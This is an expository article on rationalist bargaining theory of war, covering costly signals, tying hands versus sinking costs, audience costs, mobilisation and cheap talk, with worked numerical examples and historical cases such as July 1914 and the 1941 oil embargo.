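# Costly signals, envoys and credible commitments before armed conflict

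## Why states cannot simply announce what they will do

Governments close to war send each other many messages, both through words, such as notes, speeches and conversations between envoys, and through actions, such as calling up reservists or pulling troops back from a border. In international relations, the study of costly signals and credible commitments is about which of these messages the other side has reason to believe. A costly signal is an action that conveys information because one kind of government would lose too much by taking it. A credible commitment is a threat or promise that a government would actually carry out. Both ideas matter most before the fighting starts, when a government knows whether it intends to fight, bargain or back down and can hide those intentions from its adversary.

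The two governments often can't sort this out by talking, even though both stand to lose if they guess wrong. The standard explanation begins with the costs of war.

### The settlement that ought to exist

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence it produces. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated this as the central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that explaining a war requires showing what kept the two sides from reaching such a settlement. It isn't enough to show that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that there was no world government to stop them.

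A numerical example shows how Fearon's model works. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to either state, and they can split it in any proportion. If they fight, A takes everything with probability 0.6, and the fighting costs A 10. A's average return from war is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and A will refuse any settlement that gives it less. B wins with probability 0.4. If war costs B 2, its average return is 40 − 2 = 38, so B will let A have as much as 62. Any split that gives A between 50 and 62 is better than war for both of them. The range is 12 wide, the sum of the two costs, because a settlement saves what both states would have lost by fighting. With the prize scaled to 1, Fearon writes the range as running from p − c(A) to p + c(B), where p is A's chance of winning and c(A) and c(B) are each state's cost of war.

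The costs of war are measured relative to the stakes, so a government that cares intensely about the disputed territory has low costs in this sense even if it expects many of its soldiers to die.

The result needs only a few assumptions. The two sides must agree that there is one true probability of A's winning, even if their private estimates differ. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they must be able to divide what they are quarrelling over. The last assumption seems the weakest, because some things can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that governments can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. As late as 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where governments can't do this, Fearon argues, the obstacle tends to be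 domestic politics rather than the nature of the thing in dispute.

### What one hidden number does

Now only B knows whether its cost of war is 2 or 20. If the cost is 20, B expects 40 − 20 = 20 from war, so it would let A take up to 80. A moves first by taking a share of the territory, and B then either accepts the loss or fights. The only amounts that make sense for A to take are 62 and 80. Taking anything in between would provoke the low-cost B just as surely as taking 80, and would earn A less from the high-cost B.

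| A's demand | If B's cost is 2 | If B's cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | B accepts: A gets 62, B keeps 38 | B accepts: A gets 62, B keeps 38 |
| 80 | B fights: A averages 50, B averages 38 | B accepts: A gets 80, B keeps 20 |

Suppose A believes that B's cost is 20 with probability q. Demanding 62 gives A 62 for certain. Demanding 80 gives it an expected 80q + 50(1 − q), or 50 + 30q, which is more than 62 when q exceeds 0.4. So if A thinks the odds are even, it will demand 80, expect 65, and end up at war half the time. A doesn't have to be stupid or bloodthirsty to take this risk, because demanding 80 gives it more on average.

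A's own costs also affect how much risk it will take. If war cost A 30 instead of 10, its average return from fighting would fall to 30, and it would hold out for 80 only when q exceeded 0.64. For the case where B's cost can take any value in a range, Fearon proves that A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough.

Letting B speak first does not help, because B has reason to claim low costs whether or not it has them. Suppose A would believe the statement "my costs are low" and demand 62 after hearing it, but demand 80 otherwise. B will make the statement if its cost is 2, but also if its cost is 20, since lying then leaves it with 38 and honesty leaves it with 20. A can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the statement, keeps its original odds and demands 80. Fearon proves a more general result. Whatever B is free to say, if saying it is costless and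 A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand as it would have made had B stayed silent, and the risk of war does not change. (He suspected that A would never randomise in any equilibrium of this game, which would extend the result to all of them, but he could not prove it.) He also notes an exception for states that meet repeatedly in similar disputes, where a reputation may be worth protecting.

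In the table, the honest low-cost B ends up with 38 whether or not A believes it, because A has all the bargaining power and B gets only its war payoff either way. A is the one that loses when it can't see B's cost. At even odds it averages 65, compared with 71 if it could. If B had enough bargaining power to keep part of what peace saves, a truthful B that A refused to believe would lose too.

### Bluster in 1914, secrecy in 1904

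Fearon asks why German leaders in July 1914 did not just ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. They hardly needed to ask Russia. On 21 July its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. But Berlin knew that Russia would have given this warning whether it was resolute or bluffing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". When Berlin heard on 26 July that Britain might join in, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether that was also a bluff.

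Meanwhile, Bethmann was also hiding how firmly Germany stood behind Austria's plans. Revealing this would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he feared losing both the Social Democrats at home and public opinion in Britain. So he avoided asking London pointed questions and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediating conference. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary saw no need for a sterner warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder for everyone.

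Governments also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. When the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1, they can eliminate the bargaining range. In the example above, if A puts its chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 50 and the low-cost B wants at least 68, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its own army had improved. It also seems to have wanted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to trust Japanese boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

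This second motive leads states to hide their resolve, whereas the weak B in the bargaining example pretends to be strong. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* models a situation in which resolved states act like unresolved ones to catch the other side unprepared. An adversary therefore can't assume it is safe because a state seems conciliatory, just as it can't believe every threat.

There is better evidence that states hide their willingness to fight than that they hide their military strength. Fearon points out that if hidden military strength mattered much, the archives should show leaders concluding from an opponent's firmness that their own chances in battle were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance. Examples of leaders revising their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, however, are very common.

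### Types, bluffs and what an action reveals

In game theory, a state's *private information* is what it knows about itself and the other side does not, such as its resolve, strength or plans. *Resolve* is how willing a state is to fight rather than concede the matter in dispute. A state's *type* is the kind of actor it is, which is hidden from the other side. In the example, A faces either a resolved type of B, with a cost of 2, or a less resolved type, with a cost of 20. *Cheap talk* is a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. A *bluff* is a threat from a type that would back down if the other side resisted.

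Slantchev's *Military Threats* distinguishes credible threats, which a state is prepared to carry out, from threats that are believed, though many writers use "credible" to mean "believed". When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, his threat was not credible, because he would not have fought if France had resisted. But the French thought he probably would, so they did not resist. Britain and France were prepared to fight in 1939, so their threat was credible, but it did not deter Hitler and they ended up at war.

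An equilibrium is a stable outcome of a model. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types act alike, so the action reveals nothing about the type, as with B's announcement. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types act differently, so the action reveals the type. To reach one, B needs a message that a weak B would not copy. A weak B gains 18 by passing for a strong one (38 instead of 20), so sending the message would have to lower its payoff by more than 18. B could take this loss at once, which is a sunk cost, or arrange to take it later only if it breaks its word, which theorists call tying one's hands.

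Many actions reveal a state's resolve only in part, as a calculation by Slantchev shows. In it, a defender's valuation of the disputed good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The defender will fight only if its valuation is above three-quarters, but it will issue a threat if the valuation is above one-half, hoping that the challenger gives way. Before any threat, the challenger puts the chance of facing a defender that will fight at one in four. After a threat, it can rule out the lower half of the valuations, and the chance rises to one in two. The challenger learns something from the threat because the risk of war deters the least interested defenders from making one. But some defenders who make threats are still bluffing, so a challenger who knows this will sometimes resist and sometimes find that the defender meant it.

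An older vocabulary, still in use, comes from Robert Jervis's 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, which distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is something an actor says or does so that others will read it, often at little cost. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarizes an index as evidence that is too costly or too much part of the actor's make-up to fake. An ambassador's warning is a signal, while the number of trains carrying troops to a frontier is closer to an index, at least while the observer thinks that nobody would run so many for show. Slantchev equates the pair with the modern terms cheap talk and costly signals, though he grants that the distinction could instead depend on whether an actor can manipulate the evidence at all. I would not push the comparison too far, because a government sends a costly signal on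 purpose but may reveal an index while trying to conceal it.

### A threat needs a promise attached

A government facing a threat has to work out whether the other side will fight, and also whether giving in will help. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't." An assurance is a promise not to attack, or not to demand more, if the other side complies. Without one, the target has no choice to make, and if it expects an attack whatever it does, it has a reason to strike first.

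A state can easily give assurances when it wants an adversary to stay where it is, because each day that the adversary stays put and nobody shoots confirms the bargain. Giving them is much harder when the state wants the adversary to move. A state that threatens "Go back a mile or I shoot" must also promise not to demand a second mile afterwards, and Schelling saw little that could prove such a promise in advance except a long record of keeping one's word.

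*The Art of Commitment* treats threats and assurances as complementary. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a later book on coercion, argues that they also conflict, because the steps that make a threat more convincing tend to make the promise of restraint less convincing. It calls this the assurance dilemma. An aircraft carrier off the coast may persuade the target that it will be attacked if it resists, but may equally persuade it that it will be attacked even if it complies.

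In the chapter's most striking case, the United States cut off about 80 percent of Japan's oil supply in 1941 to force a change of policy. Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions on 28 August, and President Roosevelt responded on 3 September with two further conditions. On 26 November, when Japan was ready to offer more, the United States added ten demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did, and chose war against a country they knew to be far stronger. The chapter concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision by itself, given how militaristic the Japanese government was. Still, a more frightening American threat would not obviously have helped, because Japanese leaders doubted that the United States would lift the embargo if they complied.

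Besides hidden intentions, a *commitment problem* can prevent a settlement. This happens when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it, as when a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. The problem can arise even if neither side is hiding anything today, so an honest statement of present intentions would not remove it, even if it were fully believed.

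## The view that costly signals reveal resolve

On this view, a resolved government can convince an adversary of its resolve by doing something that an unresolved government would find too costly to copy. A press release is cheap talk because an unresolved government could issue the same one. Officials reason this way as well as theorists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO put about 40,000 troops under its command in the eastern part of the alliance and more than 100,000 on heightened alert. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said this was "to send a very clear message to Moscow". *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) quotes him along with American defence officials who spoke in similar terms about deployments and exercises after Russia seized Crimea.

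Expense alone is weak evidence of resolve, though, because a rich government might pay for a large military exercise and still intend to give way. As in the earlier bargaining example, the signal reveals resolve only if an unresolved state would lose more by sending it than it would gain by passing for a resolved one.

### Paying at once, or paying only for a retreat

Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. In the introduction to a book on the subject, Reiter (2025) traces interest in this idea to the United States' need after 1945 to convince other governments that it would go to war over the security commitments it had taken on around the world.

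Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared tying hands with sinking costs, for instance by mobilising troops. In his version, leaders tie their hands by creating an *audience cost*, a penalty that voters, rival politicians or foreign governments will impose on a leader who makes a public commitment and then backs down. A president who promises on television to defend an island faces this penalty only if somebody attacks it and the president backs down.

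In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. If some unresolved leaders copied the signal, the challenger would discount it, and resolved leaders would do better to send a somewhat larger one, up to the point where copying was no longer worthwhile. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He admitted that the no-bluffing result was puzzling, because the reasoning behind it seems plausible but does not work in every real crisis.

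An earlier article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), shows how audience costs could build up during a crisis. In its model, two leaders face each other in public, and each decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the confrontation lasts, the higher the audience costs of backing down. Leaders who care little about the dispute therefore back down early, while those costs are still low, so a leader who stays in gives the other side some evidence of resolve. If both stay in long enough, backing down becomes worse for each of them than fighting, and they fight.

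In Fearon's model, the observable balance of military power and interests has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both governments already took it into account when they decided to enter the dispute. The outcome then depends on which leader would lose more by backing down. Fearon expected this to be the leader with the stronger domestic audience, typically the democratic one, and concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. He counted kings, rival ministers and politburos among the audiences that had played this role, along with voters.

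### How large the signal must be

Sawada and his co-authors set the two methods side by side in one model, and the values they use for an illustration are easy to work through by hand. A defender holds something that a challenger wants. The model has these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ω^H | What the prize is worth to a resolved defender | 3 |
| ω^L | What it is worth to an unresolved defender | 0.8 |
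| p | The defender's chance of winning a war | 0.6 |
| c_d | What a war costs the defender | 1.5 |
| c_c | What a war costs the challenger | 0.4 |
| v_c | What the prize is worth to the challenger | Anything from 0 to 2.5, all equally likely |
| s | The size of the signal | The defender chooses it |

Only the defender knows whether it values the prize at 3 or 0.8, and only the challenger knows v_c. The defender sends a signal, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then either fights or gives up the prize and gets a payoff of 0.

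War is worth pω − c_d to the defender. For the resolved type this is 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3, which is better than giving up. For the unresolved type it is 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02, so it gives up. A challenger that is certain of meeting the unresolved type therefore always attacks. One that is certain of meeting the resolved type expects 0.4v_c − 0.4 from attacking, which is positive only when v_c is above 1. With v_c spread evenly from 0 to 2.5, the chance that it falls below 1 is 0.4. The authors call this probability that a challenger stays away when it knows the defender will fight F₁. The other 60 percent of challengers value the prize too highly to be deterred.

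An unresolved defender that passes for resolved thus has a 40 percent chance of keeping something it values at 0.8, which is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A sunk cost of 0.32 cancels this gain, so the unresolved defender has no reason to send the signal. If the defender could spend only in steps of 0.1, it would have to spend 0.4. The resolved defender keeps the prize 40 percent of the time and fights the other 60 percent, for an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.38. Subtracting the signal's cost leaves 1.06, still far more than the 0.3 it would get if every challenger thought it was unresolved and attacked.

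An audience cost has to be larger to deter an unresolved defender from bluffing. A defender that bluffed with a public commitment would incur the penalty only if the challenger attacked anyway, which happens 60 percent of the time. The penalty s must therefore satisfy 0.6s = 0.32, which gives s = 8/15, or about 0.53. Neither type of defender ever incurs it, because the unresolved one stays silent and the resolved one fights if attacked. The resolved defender therefore keeps the full 1.38.

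Leaders in Fearon's model prefer tying hands to sinking costs because both methods give the challenger exactly the same information, but only sinking costs requires a resolved state to spend resources. This holds provided that the state's domestic audience would punish a retreat severely enough.

### How tying hands can bring more war

In the example so far, the risk of war is the same whichever method the defender uses. War happens only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nothing deters. If the two types of defender are equally likely, the chance of war is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent.

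The extra danger arises when an audience cost is large enough to make an unresolved defender fight. That defender loses 1.02 on average by fighting. If it would lose more than that by backing down after a public promise, it will fight for something it would otherwise have given up. It might still choose to make the promise if doing so would deter enough challengers.

If the challenger's value lies between 0 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 2.5, a defender certain to fight deters two challengers in three. An unresolved defender that ties its hands then expects 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1.02, or about 0.19, which is more than the 0 it gets by admitting weakness. So both types tie their hands, and war follows one time in three, whichever type the defender is. If the defender could only sink costs, the unresolved type would give way, and with even odds between the types, war would follow one time in six.

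In this second case, the public commitment creates resolve instead of revealing the defender's original resolve. It doesn't matter to the challenger which type made the promise, because either will fight. Sawada and colleagues show that whenever a defender can create an audience cost large enough either to separate the types or to commit the unresolved type to fighting, its average payoff is higher than with any sunk-cost signal. This gives a government choosing its own strategy a reason to tie its hands. Anyone who also counts the losses of the challenger or third parties has less reason to favor doing so.

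### When voters would forgive a retreat

These results depend on large audience costs, which many researchers doubt are available. In the first example, where the challenger's value runs up to 2.5 and the types are equally likely, a maximum penalty of 0.2 would be too small to stop an unresolved defender from bluffing. If it never bluffed, the challenger would believe every promise, so the defender would gain by bluffing. If it always bluffed, the challenger would attack so often that the defender would lose by bluffing. In equilibrium it bluffs 40 percent of the time. A challenger that hears the promise now puts the chance of facing a resolved defender at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), about 71 percent, and the promise deters only one challenger in five. A resolved defender's payoff falls from 1.38 to 0.84, and the probability of war rises from 30 to 40 percent, because challengers that would have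 left a resolved state alone now attack one that might be bluffing.

With a maximum penalty of 0.1, both resolved and unresolved defenders always make the promise. Silence would mark a defender as unresolved, and the penalty is too small to deter unresolved defenders from promising. The challenger learns nothing, so the promise is no more effective than silence would be if promises were impossible. The only difference is that unresolved defenders now incur a penalty when they retreat. A weak audience is therefore worse for the defender than none. At even odds, the defender's average payoff is 0.35 with no penalty, 0.31 with a maximum penalty of 0.1, and 0.42 with a maximum of 0.2.

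A state in this position may do better by spending money. With these numbers, the formula puts the threshold at an audience cost of about 0.31. A defender that can create a higher audience cost should tie its hands, however likely it is to be resolved. Below the threshold, sinking costs is better unless resolved defenders are common. If the most the defender can create is 0.2, for instance, sinking costs is better until the chance of being resolved reaches roughly 85 percent. Above that, tying hands is better, because the defender would almost always pay the sunk cost of 0.32, while the bluffing that undermines public promises would be rare.

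### Choosing the signal before knowing one's own mind

The original proposal in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* is that the defender fix its signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about the prize. For example, it might pass a law under which the army carries out an expensive exercise if the government turns out to be resolved and does nothing otherwise. The defender gives up only the choice of which signal to send. It doesn't promise to fight and can still back down later.

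In the ordinary case, a resolved defender's signal has to cost 0.32, because an unresolved defender would be tempted to copy anything less costly. If the law fixes which signal each type sends, an unresolved defender can't copy. The challenger then only needs to see a difference between the two types, so the least costly visible action is enough, at 0.1 in the example. At even odds the defender bears this cost half the time, so its average payoff is 0.5 × 1.38 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.64.

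| What the defender can do, at even odds | Its average payoff | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 44% |
| Create an audience cost of up to 0.1 | 0.31 | 44% |
| Create an audience cost of up to 0.2 | 0.42 | 40% |
| Sink a cost of 0.32 | 0.53 | 30% |
| Sink a cost of 0.1 under a rule fixed in advance | 0.64 | 30% |
| Create an audience cost of 8/15 | 0.69 | 30% |

The rule can also reverse the usual meaning of a costly signal. Suppose the defender has an 80 percent chance of being resolved and the signal costs 0.1. The expected cost is 0.08 if the resolved type sends the signal and 0.02 if the unresolved type does, and the challenger learns just as much either way. The rule with the lower expected cost therefore has the unresolved defender send the signal and the resolved one do nothing, so a quiet border becomes the sign of a state that will fight. Sawada and colleagues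 prove that the meaning should reverse whenever the chance of being resolved is above one half.

An unresolved government under that rule would have to pay for an exercise whose only effect is to announce that it will back down, so it would have every reason to ignore the law. Sawada and colleagues suggest that legislation or automated systems could hold it to the rule, and they point to existing arrangements that have some of the necessary parts. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert level of American forces that day because the Soviet Union would read it as a sign. He also wanted the Strategic Air Command to stand down soon because the alert was burning out spare parts. However, American leaders chose that alert level themselves and could have chosen it to mislead. A harder problem is that resolve is private information. Unless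 somebody outside the government can observe it, the government can trigger the wrong signal by misreporting it. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to later research, though it seems likely to be the normal case.

### A second witness at home

In Fearon's account, a domestic audience punishes a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Kenneth Schultz argued in 1998 that foreign governments also learn from domestic politics earlier, while the threat is still in force, because an opposition party has its own reasons to support or attack the threat.

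An opposition party wants to win the next election. If the government is likely to carry out its threat and gain by it, a party that opposed the threat will look foolish, so it has reason to support it. If the government is bluffing, or is about to start a war that voters will regret, the opposition gains by saying so early. If the opposition knows enough about the government's intentions to tell these situations apart, its support gives an adversary a second reason to believe the threat, because the opposition would gain from exposing a bluff. Its dissent makes the threat less believable. A democratic government that expects dissent should bluff less often, so the threats it does make ought to be more credible.

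British ministers complained of this during the Suez crisis. Lord Salisbury told the House of Lords in May 1957 that Cairo Radio had broadcast nearly all the speeches made by Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, but had not done the same for Prime Minister Anthony Eden's. He thought Gaitskell's speeches could only have weakened Britain in President Nasser's eyes. But Britain invaded Egypt despite Labour's opposition, so anyone in Cairo who had taken the speeches as proof of a bluff would have been wrong. An opposition's support can also mislead, because when voters are in a patriotic mood, it may endorse a threat that it privately thinks is empty.

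### Mobilisation and the two-step route to war

Mobilisation, which theorists often give as an example of a sunk cost, does not fit Fearon's definition well. Fearon defined a sunk-cost signal as an action that leaves the relative value of fighting and giving in unchanged, but troops at the border change it by improving the odds of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004; published as a journal article in 2005) models mobilisation as having two effects. It sinks costs, because the state pays for it whatever happens, and it ties hands, because a state that is better prepared for war has less reason to back down. Slantchev took this as an argument against the idea that democracies have a special ability to make themselves believed, since neither effect depends on voters watching and a dictator can also call up reservists.

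In his model, a state that holds some territory decides how much to mobilise. A challenger sees this and decides whether to mobilise in turn. The holder can then give in or resist, and if it resists, the challenger must attack or withdraw. Each side's chance of winning is roughly its share of all the forces mobilised. Everyone knows that the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder and that war would cost it 0.2. Only the challenger knows its own valuation, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

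Slantchev worked through two examples that differ only in the challenger's cost of war. In the first, this cost is high, at 0.35. The holder mobilises a token force of 0.07. Challengers with a valuation below 0.33 do not mobilise. All the others mobilise 0.33, and the holder gives in to them without a fight. Those with valuations between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, because they would have backed down if the holder had resisted. The holder gives in because it knows that 13 percent of the challengers that mobilise are bluffing, while the other 87 percent would attack and probably defeat its token force.

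Fearon's conclusion that nobody bluffs therefore depends on keeping the two kinds of cost separate. When one action imposes both, a holder may knowingly leave itself open to bluffs. In this example, it could prevent all bluffing by mobilising 0.28, four times as much, but it would then be worse off on average.

In the second example the challenger's cost of war is only 0.01, and the holder now mobilises 0.25. Challengers with valuations below 0.36 do not mobilise, and those above 0.55 mobilise 0.50, which is enough to make the holder give in. Those in between go to war, because they value the territory enough to fight for it but not enough to mobilise a force that would make the holder give in. War breaks out 19 percent of the time overall, and 30 percent of the time once the challenger has mobilised. Neither side is bluffing, and neither is mistaken about the other when the fighting starts,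 because the size of the challenger's army has revealed its valuation.

This differs from the account of war in Fearon's 1995 article, where a state fights because it misjudged how much its opponent would concede. Suppose the challenger values the territory at 0.5. Had the holder known this from the start, it would have mobilised 0.37 and the challenger would have given up immediately. Because it did not know, it mobilised 0.25, which is too little to deter this challenger. The challenger would have frightened the holder into surrender if the holder had mobilised 0.23 or less, but at 0.25 doing so is not quite worthwhile. Both sides therefore prefer to fight, and they still do after the holder learns how much the challenger values the territory.

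In Slantchev's model, the most resolved challengers are not the most likely to end up at war, because they pay for so much force that the other side gives in. Both sides arm more heavily in some of the model's peaceful outcomes than in some of its wars. In models where the odds of victory are fixed, by contrast, a state that expects more from war gets better settlements but runs a higher risk of fighting.

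In the model, the two states cannot split the territory once the armies have revealed everything, though the bargaining argument suggests they would. Slantchev replies that some disputes are about a line that one side insists the other must not cross. He cites President Bush's terms for the last meeting with Iraq in January 1991, which began "no negotiations, no compromises". This explanation fits the Gulf War reasonably well but is less convincing for a dispute over a border province. In that case, the two-step story needs some other obstacle to a settlement, such as fear of a surprise attack during the talks.

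### Costs that come later, and costs that a war would repay

If mobilisation combines different signalling mechanisms, it would help to identify them all. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) notes that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These differences allow two other combinations, which Quek also names.

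| | The sender bears it whatever it does later | It depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The cost comes now | *Sunk cost*: building a nuclear base in an allied country | *Reducible cost*: building shelters, which will save lives if war comes |
| The cost comes later | *Installment cost*: guarding and running the base for years | *Tied-hands cost*: the penalty for abandoning a public threat |

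Installment costs, which are paid over time, can be larger than the more visible initial outlay. By Quek's rough estimate, the United States spends about $260 million a year to maintain the weapons at one NATO nuclear base, while the special infrastructure for storing such weapons at existing airbases cost $384 million in all. Observers have to guess whether the payments will continue. Some will, because dismantling a base is also expensive. Others could stop the next year, so the signaller may need to tie its hands to make those future payments believable.

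A reducible cost is one that the sender incurs now but can at least partly recover by carrying out its threat. A government that buys ammunition before a war has less to buy during it, and one that moves civilians away from a border can expect fewer deaths if war comes. Such steps lower the cost of fighting relative to backing down, even if they don't improve the government's chances of winning. A state that never fights recovers none of the initial cost.

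Quek uses this to explain a problem that Jervis raised in 1970. President Kennedy's measures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 cost little and barely improved the American military position, so it was unclear why Khrushchev should have taken them seriously. Some of them, such as the civil defence programme and the plans for fallout shelters, would have been useful only in a war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received the report shortly before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. He received it together with news that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be imminent, so the hospital order alone does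 not explain his proposal. The order may also have impressed him because it was part of a real war plan, which would make it closer to what Jervis called an index than to a deliberate signal.

Quek ran survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017 to test the four mechanisms separately. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2. This is some evidence that people find the logic natural when they are told the cost as a number, but governments in a crisis have to estimate both the cost and how much of it a war would offset.

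The formal case for reducible costs is also unsettled. Slantchev describes a 2003 model by Rector that treated mobilisation as paying part of the costs of war in advance and found that it signalled nothing. Slantchev attributes this result to the model ignoring how mobilisation ties hands. If he is right, paying for a war in advance persuades the other side mainly because it makes the sender readier to fight. Quek's reducible cost would then seem closely related to tying hands rather than a separate mechanism.

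### Raising a risk that both sides share

All these signals involve losing money, lives or office. Schelling thought that a state could also signal to a rival nuclear power by accepting danger. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because everyone knows that carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can take a step that makes such a war slightly more likely to start by accident, through a local commander's decision or a misread radar screen. For example, warships ordered to stop other ships may fire before either government has decided on war. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and he described crises between nuclear powers as competitions in risk-taking.

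For example, suppose that getting its way is worth 10 to one government and 30 to another, while conceding is worth 0 and a nuclear war is worth −90 to each. A step that carries a risk r of war and otherwise wins the dispute is worth 10(1 − r) − 90r to the first government, which is positive only if r is below 10 percent. For the second government, the limit is 25 percent. A step with a 15 percent risk would therefore be a convincing signal, because only the more resolved government would prefer it to conceding.

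Real crises move in smaller steps. Each side can raise the risk a little, then wait to see whether the other gives up. Three steps of 5 percent each add up to a risk of about 14 percent, and the less resolved government in the example would not have planned to take all three. The longer an opponent stays in, the more resolved it appears. Less committed governments also drop out as the crisis continues in Fearon's 1994 model, but there the penalty for retreating increases, rather than the risk that neither side will get the chance to retreat. That risk also falls on both countries, whichever of them took the last step.

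Robert Powell turned Schelling's account into formal models, which he published as a book in 1990. In Slantchev's summary of the result, the state willing to run the greatest risk does not necessarily get the best bargain. Each side has to decide how long to hold on without knowing the other's limit. A government prepared to accept a 25 percent risk may concede at the first step if it believes its opponent would accept 40 percent, even if the opponent would have stopped at 10.

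## The view that private talks and special envoys can be believed

Governments near war spend a lot of time talking in private, as well as sending the costly signals discussed so far. Theorists find that cheap talk can carry information when the two sides have more than one dispute, have earlier or later dealings, or have someone to carry messages between them, because a liar then has something to lose from what the other side does next. Fearon's argument about cheap talk implies that much private talk is wasted, but the example of A and B includes none of these conditions.

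### Losing the use of one's word

Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) models states that face repeated disputes and care about some far more than others. A state with a reputation for honesty can get its way on an important issue by saying that it will fight. If an adversary catches it bluffing, others stop believing it for a while, and it becomes less likely to get what it wants. It therefore has a reason to admit when an issue is minor and concede it.

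In a simple example, the prospect of distrust deters a state from bluffing if adversaries remember a bluff for two disputes, but not if they remember it for only one. Suppose half of the state's disputes are over something worth 10 to it, which it would fight for, and half are over something worth 2, which it wouldn't. Fighting over an important dispute yields 4 on average. Six adversaries in ten give way to a threat they trust, and none give way to one they don't. Bluffing over a minor dispute therefore gains the state 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. Four times in ten, the adversary resists and exposes the bluff. While the resulting distrust lasts, an important dispute is worth only 4 to the state, instead of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Since half of all disputes are important, the state loses an average of 1.8 per dispute. The expected loss from bluffing is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 if adversaries remember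 the bluff for one dispute, which is less than the gain of 1.2, and 1.44 if they remember it for two, which is more.

*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) retells one of Sartori's cases. In 1968 President Johnson made no threat over Czechoslovakia but stressed that the United States remained committed to Berlin. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have made his word on Berlin less credible.

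The argument is weakest where the present dispute matters more than all later ones together, as it may for a government that expects to lose power or territory in the coming war. A reputation for honesty can also conflict with a reputation for firmness, because a state that openly concedes minor issues protects its reputation for honesty but risks looking weak. The statistical study *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that a state's past actions were closely connected to whether others later started disputes with it, even when the circumstances differed. This is evidence that governments remember firmness, but it doesn't show that they separately remember who told the truth.

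### Letting the other side yield quietly

Audience-cost models focus on the leader who makes a threat. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) added the target's domestic audience. A leader who gives in to a public ultimatum looks humiliated at home, so a public threat makes it harder for both the target and the sender to back down.

For example, suppose the target would lose 5 by giving in and 10 in a war. After a private threat, it believes there is a 55 percent chance that the sender will fight. Resisting then carries an expected loss of 5.5, so the target gives in. A public threat raises that chance to 75 percent but also adds 3 to the loss from giving in. The target now expects to lose 7.5 by resisting and 8 by giving in, so it resists. The private threat succeeds despite being less credible because the target loses less by giving in to it.

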